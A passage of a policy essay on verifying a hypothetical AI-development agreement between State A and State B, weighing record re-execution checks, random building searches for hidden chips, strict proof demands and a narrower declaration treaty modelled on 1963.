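State A can apply the same test. Suppose a legislator in State B insists on re-executing ten times as many records. This would expose few secrets, because the work runs on guarded machines. But 23 perfect checks already give State B a 95% chance of catching the forbidden run if State A has falsely recorded it, and more checks would not find hidden chips. State A can easily grant the demand, and disagreement over it would be a poor reason to delay an agreement.

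Another legislator wants the right to search any building in State A, which would at least address the weakest part of the system. But if 10,000 buildings could hold the chips and State B searched 50 at random each year, it would have a 0.5% chance per year of finding the right one. If intelligence narrowed the list to 200, the chance would be 25%. Most of the benefit comes from the shorter list, so State B could settle for a few limited visits to named buildings. State B would then also reveal much less when State A asked for the same right in return.

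A demand for proof that State B has a 90% chance of finding 5,000 hidden chips is harder to judge, because the violation matters but nobody can supply the proof. If State B is well ahead and expects the first capable model to be decisive, it may be right to refuse an agreement without that proof. If it is close behind State A, or thinks a race is likely to end in an accident, refusing could leave it worse off than accepting a 50% chance of finding the chips.

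State B could also sign a narrower agreement, as in 1963, limited to the part it can check. This might be a duty to declare training runs at known data centres, without any cap on their size. State A could still train in secret, but a missed violation would harm State B less because it would not have stopped its own research in return. State B would also learn more about State A's large clusters than it knows now.
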